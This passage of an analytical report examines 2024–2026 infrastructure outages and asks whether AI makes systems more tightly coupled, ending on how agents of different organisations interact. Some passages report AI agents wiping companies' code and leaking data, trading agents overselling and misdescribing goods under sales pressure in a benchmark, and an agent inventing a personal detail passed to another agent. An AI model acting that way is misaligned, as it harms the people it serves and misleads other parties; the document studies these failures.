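On 30 November, the night before the first of two congressional hearings, L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse because one circuit had recently been changed from copper to fibre. The company said it had acted immediately to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. Hanson (2026) points out in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris did not name the manufacturer or explain why the flood had spread across the country.

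HPE replied that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that nobody had asked HPE for the software change. HPE also said the device is a bridge between old and new circuits, not a router. These statements make Cisco the most likely recipient of the request, but Cisco has not commented, and L3Harris would not tell Burke which company it meant.

Bedford gave the FAA's account to a House subcommittee on 1 December. He attributed the nationwide ground stop to a bad installation and a bad configuration on a faulty fibre line, together with a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls the bad installation the preliminary root cause, so the finding could still change.

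The next day Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, which created a "loop of data". "This was our vendor's error," he said. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) notes that his explanation differed somewhat from Bedford's, which emphasised the fibre line. Duffy also faulted L3Harris for monitoring the network poorly and admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor much more closely.

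These explanations can all be true. A faulty line may have kept the device from configuring itself, the forced installation may have left it broadcasting, and the old routers may have been unable to handle the broadcasts. The disagreement is mostly about who should have prevented this, and each side has a lot of money at stake. L3Harris has a contract worth $1.7 billion, which could grow to $3.5 billion. HPE sells the new equipment, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old equipment.

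Bedford's explanation, that several causes combined, fits the evidence best so far. L3Harris had installed 68 similar Juniper devices without trouble, so an incompatibility alone does not seem to have been enough to cause the outage. A router that technicians had installed at a Texas site a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, and a single forced installation in Arkansas does not readily explain that.

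It also sounds much like Perrow's system accident, in which small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. But Hopkins's objection, that managers had the warnings they needed, has force here too. The failed attempt of 21 October was one warning. Another was an outage in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later became L3Harris, misconfigured a router while doing the same kind of work and delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated that outage, and Matthew Hampton, a former assistant inspector general, told Funk that the FAA had long supervised its contractors poorly.

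Engineers had known for 17 years that one badly configured router could disturb the whole network. A limit on how many connection attempts any site may send would probably have contained the flood whatever had started it, so nobody needed to predict the exact combination of causes, which may have been impossible. Leveson's method leads to this sort of rule because it starts with the outcome to be prevented.

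The two organisations disagree even about access to the evidence. Duffy told the Senate that he could not get the logs because L3Harris owns them. The company disputes that it withheld them, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. Shortly after Duffy's testimony, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and the company welcomed this.

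Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy that the FAA should supervise contractors at every step. He answered that people with the necessary skills are hard to hire. The FAA now plans to have another company monitor L3Harris. This may shorten the next diagnosis, but it will also add one more organisation whose information has to reach the right people in time.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack. It runs deep inside Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a small configuration file to help the software recognise a new kind of suspicious behaviour. The file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the last one, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

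CrowdStrike reported in its root cause analysis that its tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never had to read that field. The program that checked new files before release also had an error and approved the faulty file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1% of those running Windows. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of these crashed each time they restarted, and somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken more than two million hours.

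The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which the same faulty file crashed each computer directly and the crashes did not spread from one computer to another. The airlines, hospitals and banks that relied on those computers then had cascading failures of their own. Only CrowdStrike could stop the file's distribution. Its customers could postpone new versions of the main software, but not files of this type.

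CrowdStrike had sent the file to every customer at once because protection against new attacks is more useful the sooner it arrives. It has since begun releasing such files in stages. If the first stage had covered only 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had then paused long enough to notice the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed. The other 99% would have received the protection later.

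### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. One AWS program plans which machines the name should point to, and three independent copies of a second program carry out the plans.

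According to AWS's public summary of the event, one copy of the automatic system was running unusually slowly and applied an old plan on top of a newer one. Another copy had just finished applying the latest plan and was deleting old ones, including the one the slow copy had applied. This left the database's regional name pointing to nothing, and the automatic system could not repair the record.

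AWS kept three copies so that the service would survive if one failed, but the fault could not have occurred with a single copy. Perrow's warning that backups bring connections of their own applies here almost literally, though the automation was conventional and did not involve AI.

The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to its address record within 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m., but most of the outage came after that. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on the database to keep its records current, and many of these had expired. When the system tried to renew them all at once, requests timed out before they could be completed and went back into the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited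 incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the backlog by 5:28 a.m.

Another safeguard then made the outage worse. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, test each server and remove those that fail. Some new servers failed only because they had not yet received their network settings, so the load balancers kept removing working capacity and putting it back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The original diagnosis had taken less than an hour, but full recovery took about 14 hours from the first failure.

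AWS could repair all of this itself. Its customers, from Snapchat to British banks, could only wait unless they had already arranged to run their services elsewhere.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on 12 November 2026, the day before the ground stop. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the service was offline for nearly a day and that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two bugs in the software that runs its network, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and another that had appeared the day before the outage.

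Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Microsoft cited increased traffic and reduced server capacity as well as bugs, and that the servers became overloaded during recovery. This fits the pattern of a metastable failure, but confirming it would require knowing whether the overload continued after Microsoft had corrected the bugs. Neither Walker nor Deutscher separates the time Microsoft spent on diagnosis from the time it spent on repair. Microsoft controlled both the software and the servers, so it was the only organisation that could end the outage.

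### How the four compare

| Outage | Cascade or common cause | Slack | Organisations | Who could halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Common cause | Almost none, since every customer received the file at once | One supplier, with customers who ran Windows | CrowdStrike could stop distribution, and the owners had to repair their machines |
| AWS | Cascade inside AWS, common cause for its customers | Too little to renew all the server records together | One supplier and its customers | AWS |
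| Microsoft | Cascade inside Microsoft, common cause for its users | Reduced server capacity at a time of higher traffic | One supplier and its customers | Microsoft |
| FAA network | Cascade that also disturbed backup lines | Little in the old routers, plenty for aircraft on the ground | FAA, L3Harris and at least two equipment makers | L3Harris for the network, the FAA for flights |

The number of organisations that an outage harmed is a poor guide to how many could have prevented it. CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft could each have removed the original fault on its own. Their customers were exposed because they depended on a single supplier, which is a serious danger, but different from a fault that lies between organisations. Only the ground stop clearly involved such a fault. HPE could inspect its own device without discovering how a 20-year-old Cisco router would respond to it, and the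 technician in El Dorado could follow or break the instructions without knowing about the damaged fibre.

L3Harris still had more control than any other organisation, since it owned the network and had both kinds of equipment on it. It could have tested the two together under a flood of messages and limited the traffic from each site. L3Harris therefore had most of the means to prevent the ground stop, and the FAA could have demanded more of it through their contract. This makes the ground stop weaker evidence than it first seems that nobody could have governed the risk.

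Faster diagnosis would have helped with some of these failures more than others. It would have shortened the AWS outage, which lasted about 14 hours, by only minutes. It might have prevented much of the delay in the ground stop, because blocking two sites was enough to stabilise the network. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, which was quick by most standards, but millions of machines still needed repair. A supplier whose updates reach everyone at once can get time to react only by releasing them more slowly.

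### Did AI contribute to the outages of November 2026?

The Microsoft outage and the ground stop were part of a cluster of disruptions. On 16 November, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use their accounts, and United Airlines lost several applications used by pilots for about 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights. A classified network at the National Security Agency failed the next day. Many people online suspected AI agents, and Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing. American officials ruled out cyberattacks.

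Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, rejected the idea that AI was to blame. She told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures are "a decades-old phenomenon". The security technologist Bruce Schneier added that people tend to see patterns in coincidences.

David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, thought the outages had a common background. He argued that organisations are pushing complicated systems to run faster and more cheaply without enough attention to how they might fail. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he said.

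Woods and Fong-Jones disagree less than the headlines about AI might suggest. Fong-Jones was discussing how the failures spread, while Woods was discussing why so little stopped them. A cascade can follow a familiar pattern and still spread further than it used to because a company has dropped a test. Neither of them gave a count of the checks that organisations had removed, so Woods's explanation remains plausible but unproven for these outages.

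AI could also have contributed indirectly, through hurried patching. AI models have recently found thousands of software vulnerabilities, which companies are rushing to fix before attackers can use them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the authorities attributed the outages to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. Prince Kohli, a software executive quoted by Deutscher, said companies often deploy fixes "without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems".

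The expected number of outages from patching is the number of patches multiplied by the chance that each one causes an outage. If companies release twice as many patches, and haste makes each one 50% more likely to cause an outage, the expected number of outages triples. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could make outages more common without writing any of the faulty code, by using up slack, in this case the time for testing.

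Patching does not explain the ground stop. L3Harris was installing a translator between old and new lines, as part of a conversion programme that was more than 70% complete. One of Microsoft's bugs was three months old. The other might have come from a recent patch, but the company's explanation, as reported, leaves this unclear. Chase blamed an internal software bug. Clayton's explanation therefore covers at most some of the outages in the cluster.

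Downdetector, a service that collects users' reports of faults, received nearly 6 million reports from Americans in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Reports can rise even when there are fewer major outages, because a single failure at a service as large as Microsoft's email can produce an enormous number of reports.

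Three outages in a month is ordinary when the average is five. If outages occur independently at that rate, about 26% of months will have three or fewer. The count also does not rule out a modest effect of AI, because even if the average had risen to six, about 15% of months would still have three or fewer. A better test would compare patches that companies rushed with patches they had time to check, but the records needed for that comparison belong to the companies.

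## Does AI make infrastructure more tightly coupled?

AI could reduce the slack in infrastructure in four ways. It can act faster than people can correct it, and it can replace the staff who would otherwise take over. Many organisations can come to depend on the same few models and data centres. The power grid and computing can also become more dependent on each other. Some writers have concluded for reasons like these that AI will bring what Perrow called normal accidents.

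### Perrow's theory applied to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged the AI of the time to be complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They predicted that coupling would tighten as companies connected models to each other and to equipment such as cars. To loosen the coupling in a car controlled by a language model, they suggested a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation.

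Their definition of tight coupling, that one part of a system can have a major effect on another, leaves out slack. A chain of ten models is still loosely coupled in Perrow's sense if somebody can hold the result for a day and check it. Their examples have the same problem. In one, a translation program turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. That was a single faulty component, and people presumably had time to ask someone who knew the language.

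Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research institute, makes a broader claim in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026): "we should assume a future of inevitable normal AI accidents". He reasons that AI agents act quickly and unpredictably, that systems are more interconnected than when Perrow wrote, and that companies are putting agents into systems Perrow considered prone to such accidents. Jackson treats the accidents as lasting losses to subtract from AI's benefits. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents and disruption, for a net gain of 5. A second country with the same gains that handled accidents slightly better, and so lost 5% less, would have a net gain of 9.75. It could eventually overtake the first even if it adopted AI later.

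Jackson assumes that coupling is tight but does not measure it. The incidents he lists include agents that wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He finds that the costs so far have been fairly modest and have mostly fallen on whoever caused them, as we would expect if organisations using AI were still loosely coupled to one another. His economic argument could hold even if coupling is loose, since frequent ordinary failures would be expensive too. But Jackson needs Perrow's normal accidents to be common, and they can be rare.

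### Decisions at machine speed

Much infrastructure already runs faster than any language model. Protective equipment on a power line can disconnect a fault in under a tenth of a second, and even without AI, the trading programs in the flash crash acted faster than people could. A language model that takes several seconds to answer would slow such systems down.

AI is more likely to tighten coupling in work that people used to do at their own pace, such as changing code, network settings or access rights. Their slowness gave others time to notice mistakes. Suppose staff take an hour to spot a faulty change. In that hour, an engineer might make two more changes, while an agent might make 200, some of which build on the faulty one. Even if the agent's error rate is a tenth of the engineer's, it will make ten times as many faulty changes per hour. Bianchi and colleagues make a similar point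 about models that are faster than people but just as error-prone.

The wiped codebases on Jackson's list show that agents can do serious damage to a company's systems, but the list doesn't show how often this happens. No one has shown that AI-driven patching caused the outages of November 2026. Companies also have a good deal of control over how fast agents change their systems. They can limit how many changes an agent makes in an hour or release its changes in stages, though this loses some of the time the agent was meant to save.

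### Staff and manual fallbacks

When automation fails, someone who is present and in practice needs to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled.

Some of the best measurements of this effect for AI come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.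 If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in experienced doctors.

There is much less evidence about infrastructure. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. This suggests that supervision is lagging behind adoption, but the figures don't measure how many companies can no longer work without AI. A company could test its own dependence by switching the AI off for a day and measuring how much of the work its staff can still do.

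### The same models and the same suppliers

A company can buy AI from two suppliers and still get the same mistake from both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture tended to make similar errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

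Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone, and if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Test questions are also very different from decisions about a power grid or a hospital. Still, the result weakens the case for using one model to check another.

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of tasks, and a company investigates whenever their answers differ. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on 1% of tasks. They give the same wrong answer on about a third of those, so the company misses the error on about one task in 300. Now suppose the second model fails on half the tasks the first fails on, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the tasks they both fail. The company then misses the error on 3% of tasks, nine times as many. These numbers are invented, apart from the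 60%, but they illustrate how a second model can be a much weaker substitute than it looks.

#### Three chatbots on 3 September 2026

Shared suppliers are a separate problem from shared errors. They were suspected as the cause when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Times below are in UTC.

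| Service | Began | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | Routing error fixed by 15:17, other errors until 16:55 | A routing error, with no cause given for the rest |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the explanations for Claude and ChatGPT. The start time for Claude is from a copy of Anthropic's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the one for Grok is from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI reported elevated errors and a successful fix on its own incident page but named no cause. A copy of its log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT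 and Codex* (2026) shows the incident open from 14:58 to 16:55.

eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* puts the overlap at 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of the trouble with Claude. If only the routing error counts, the overlap shrinks to 34 minutes. eWeek left out Google's Gemini because reports about it were too inconsistent.

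ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* found no sign of a failure at a big cloud company, which would have been the obvious common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said its services were running normally.

A link between Claude and Grok is more plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to use all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The two services also began having problems within four minutes of each other. But if Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else, so a common failure would have had to affect something the two sites shared, such as power or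 a network connection. Neither company has confirmed a link.

The coincidence was more surprising if these services rarely fail. Suppose each has problems 1% of the time, in incidents that last three hours and are independent of the others. All three would then have problems at once about once a century. At 5%, this would happen about once a year. If a single failure in Memphis did hit both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence left to explain is an unrelated incident at OpenAI at the same time. The chance of that is about 2% if each service has problems 1% of the time, and about 10% if the figure is 5%. A cause common to all three is therefore not needed to explain that morning's incidents.

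A business that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup under a separate contract might still have lost both services to a single failure in Memphis. It would have had little way of knowing this, because customers seldom see which data centre handles their requests.

### Data centres and the power grid

AI needs the power grid, and grid operators make some use of AI, for example to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The grid's dependence on AI looks much weaker than the dependence Buldyrev and colleagues modelled, since an operator who loses a forecast can use an older one and call on spare generation. In the best-documented failures, data centres instead react to a fault on the grid, and their reaction disturbs the grid.

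#### Six dips in 82 seconds

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

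When a line fails, protective equipment disconnects it and then tries to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the voltage in the area dipped every time the equipment tried again. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 thousandths of a second. The last column of the table is calculated from NERC's recorded times.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | What happened | Dips in the past minute |
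|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The device fails | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line reconnect | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end tries again | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end tries again | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | First end, last attempt | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | Second end, last attempt | 2 |

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over the moment the voltage drops. Many battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count disturbances. Typically, if they detect three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand.

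At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it data-centre demand. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it.

A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level. Operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage, and nothing worse happened. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but nobody had expected to lose so much demand.

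NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection sequence and the counters. It is sensible to try a line several times, and to disconnect from a grid that keeps flickering. The case is a clear example of interaction-level risk, because an engineer who inspected either system alone would have found it working as designed.

The recorded times also suggest that either side could have prevented most of the loss. If the utility had waited about a minute before its second round of attempts, as it did before the third, no minute would have contained three dips. If the data centres had set their counters to five instead of three, they would have stayed connected, because no minute contained more than four dips. These conclusions are calculated from the recorded times, not reported by NERC, and they assume that all the counters had typical settings. Either side could have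 acted, but it would have needed to know the other's settings.

NERC does not say how much of the computing involved AI. NERC (2026) has since reviewed similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines, so the problem can occur without AI. AI matters here mainly because it adds demand, which increases how much demand can disappear at once.

#### A larger repeat

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM runs the grid there and across much of the eastern United States. According to preliminary findings from its review with the local utility, Dominion, about 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, from just under 100,000.

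The 2024 event was close to a common-cause failure, since the same dips reached all the data centres. The 2026 event also involved a cascade, because the first wave of departures caused the second. Each megawatt in the first wave led to about 0.37 megawatts in the second. This ratio works like *R* in the spreading model, and it would probably rise if companies put more sensitive equipment in the same area. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030.

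PJM's operators cut generation and had the system back within its limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty. The grid had enough slack for people to contain this failure. The data centres kept working on their own generators, but the backup power that gave them slack also caused a shock to the grid. An owner who looked only at the servers would have counted the morning as a success.

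#### What NERC and others have required since

The remedy is a "ride-through" requirement that equipment stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics were also set to disconnect too easily, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them.

In September 2025, NERC sent the industry recommendations after load losses that, as NERC (2026) acknowledged, planning studies had not predicted. The replies showed that utilities and other registered organisations generally lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026, NERC therefore issued its strongest kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven essential actions. NERC explained in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that demand was disappearing within seconds, "leaving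 little or no room for real-time responses".

The alert applied only to organisations registered with NERC, which did not include data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event yet, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for computing loads. The first phase is due by 31 December but will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

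Without waiting for NERC's second phase, PJM asked FERC in November to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing data centres to comply (PJM, 2026). PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, which seems likely because the first wave of disconnections set off the second. If so, changing some settings can loosen this coupling considerably, even while AI's demand for power keeps growing.

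### Can AI restore slack?

AI can also give people more time by detecting faults sooner or diagnosing them faster. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained a language model to find which code change caused a problem. In tests on past investigations, the model used only what engineers had known at the start and put the responsible change on its shortlist 42% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure today is probably much higher.

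Faster diagnosis alone would have done little to shorten the Claude outage of 3 September. Anthropic announced 15 minutes after its first notice that it had identified the cause, but deploying a fix took almost another two and a half hours. In the 2024 Virginia incident, most of the lost demand disappeared within 16 seconds of the first fault, and diagnosing the cause at that moment would not have restored it. Automatic rerouting is better suited to failures this fast, but it needs spare capacity elsewhere, which may depend on the same supplier.

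AI data centres can also make the grid more flexible by using less power when demand is high. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, Colangelo and colleagues (2025) used software to slow or postpone less urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* reports that the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours during high demand, while more important jobs still met their performance targets. A cluster that size uses well under a megawatt, far less than the thousands of megawatts in Virginia. The trial also dealt with a shortage that operators could foresee.

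Even so, the result counts against the idea that AI must tighten the coupling between computing and power. Much of the work in an AI data centre can wait, unlike the work of a hospital or a railway. Whether this gives the grid more slack depends on how many spare power stations its operators build. If they build fewer because data centres have promised to cut demand, the grid will depend on the software that makes those cuts to work on the hottest day of the year.

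## What goes wrong when AI agents of different organisations interact?

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. When two agents interact, each one's observations include the other's output. The second agent acts on a message, a price or an edited file from the first, and its response may return to the first as new input.

A company can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know what this loop will do, because the company has to guess what other agents will send. Suppose an agent can follow any of ten conventions for filling in an order. Its owner has ten cases to test, but two such agents can meet in 100 combinations, and five in 100,000. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, that governance should target the whole system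 of interacting agents, since its failures "do not decompose across individual agents".

### An insurance claim that both companies get right

Imagine a car that needs €3,000 of repairs. The driver's insurance policy has an excess of €500, the part of the cost the driver must pay. The garage's agent sends the claim to the insurer's agent, which decides how much to pay. The garage's agent then bills the driver for the rest.

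The garage's agent subtracts the excess before it sends the claim, so it asks for €2,500. The insurer's agent treats this as the full cost of the repair, subtracts the excess again and pays €2,000. The garage's agent bills the driver for the remaining €1,000.

The garage has received its €3,000, and the insurer has deducted one excess from the claim, as the policy requires. The driver has paid the excess twice, even though both companies' accounts balance.

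| | Insurer's agent expects the full cost | Insurer's agent expects the cost minus the excess |
|---|---|---|
| **Garage's agent sends €3,000** | Insurer pays €2,500, driver pays €500 | Insurer pays €3,000, driver pays nothing |
| **Garage's agent sends €2,500** | Insurer pays €2,000, driver pays €1,000 | Insurer pays €2,500, driver pays €500 |

Either convention works if both agents follow it. Similarly, the two aircraft over Überlingen would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same rule about whom to obey. Testing the garage's agent alone would show only that it subtracts correctly, not whether the other agent follows the same convention.

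Two clerks with a paper form could make the mistake in this invented example, and agents would mainly increase its scale. At 400 such claims a week, drivers would overpay by €200,000 a week. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar point about purchasing. Agents let a company bargain with suppliers that were never worth a person's time, so both the gains and any systematic errors affect many more transactions.

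The insurer could fix this easily by requiring every garage to use a claim form that lists the full cost, the excess and the amount requested separately. But it would first have to know that there was a problem, and its own records would not show one. If a driver complained, each company would truthfully reply that its own figures were correct.

### Errors in a chain with one owner

Researchers can follow an error from agent to agent most easily when one team controls the whole chain. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) built chains of three agents, in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions in programming, logic and general reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken those three.

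According to the published tables, the planner was wrong in 901 of 5,384 runs, and the final answer was still wrong in about 690. The two later agents, one of which was there specifically to find mistakes, reduced the number of wrong answers by less than a quarter. However, no model in either of these roles turned a correct answer into a wrong one more than 2% of the time.

Barrak also compared loose chains, in which each agent just passed its answer on, with structured chains, which used a fixed format for each handover and recorded every step. An all-Claude chain scored 61% on the programming questions when loose and 98% when structured. But in the structured chains, Claude was already right about 96% of the time as planner, before any other agent had contributed, although it had scored only 54% on the same questions by itself. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the way the first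 agent had to answer, rather than from agents catching one another's errors.

This suggests that clear formats may help more than additional reviewers. But a group of agents can do worse than one strong agent. Barrak cites earlier research in which this happened because coordination took effort and errors cascaded.

A single company that owns all the agents can at least store the whole record and work out where an error began. If the planner, executor and critic belonged to three companies, each would hold only part of the record and might have commercial reasons to keep it private. Barrak's method of assigning blame also requires the correct answer, which a company usually doesn't have when its agents are doing real work.

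### Agents that trade for different people

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where 100 agents had separate interests, each acting for a different fictional person with goods to sell and a budget. After 30 simulated days, they put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the market for another week. They repeated this in three markets and under different instructions.

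The ordinary instructions told agents to list only things they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. With sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break the rules. One agent promised its only tablet for sale to two buyers.

Each of those two negotiations could look reasonable to the buyer's agent, which could not see the other one. Overselling differs from the insurance claim because one party, the seller's agent, had the information to see the whole mistake. Its owner could have made it check earlier promises, and the marketplace could have reserved an item as soon as a seller accepted an offer. The researchers left out the reservation step to imitate markets where people arrange sales by message.

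The researchers also told the 20 agents to exploit other traders. The share of the agents' sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15% to 33%. But the share of all their deals that the platform recorded as completed only fell from 86% to 83%, so anyone monitoring the market by that figure would have seen little change.

Inspection worked much better. Under the adversarial instructions, the agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that every inspection exposed any missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer refused it, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18. Real inspections are less reliable, but the calculation is a good argument for checking goods when they change hands. Such a check limits the damage whether the problem comes from the seller's agent's dishonesty, confusion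 or haste.

#### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025, without asking them to approve any sale. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each agent represented a different person, but Anthropic supplied every model and ran the marketplace, so one company could have stopped all the trading.

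Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of them, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker one represented others. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when the weaker one did, with the same buyer. On average, a seller with the stronger model earned $2.68 more for the same item, and the median price in the market was $12.

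People with the weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a balanced deal, participants rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. They could have discovered the difference only by comparing their results with those of a better agent, and nobody would run that comparison for them in an ordinary market.

Other mistakes were harmless. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a recent house move, which went directly into the other agent's input. An invented delivery date or medical history passed on in the same way could cause harm.

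### High prices without an agreement

Competing sellers sometimes keep prices high without ever agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month while both charge a high price, and 6 while they compete. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 for one month, after which the rival competes for good. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit next month. Keeping the price high pays if

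10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 14 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which is true when *δ* is at least 0.5. Sellers patient enough to care about later months will hold the high price, provided that each can see what the other charges.

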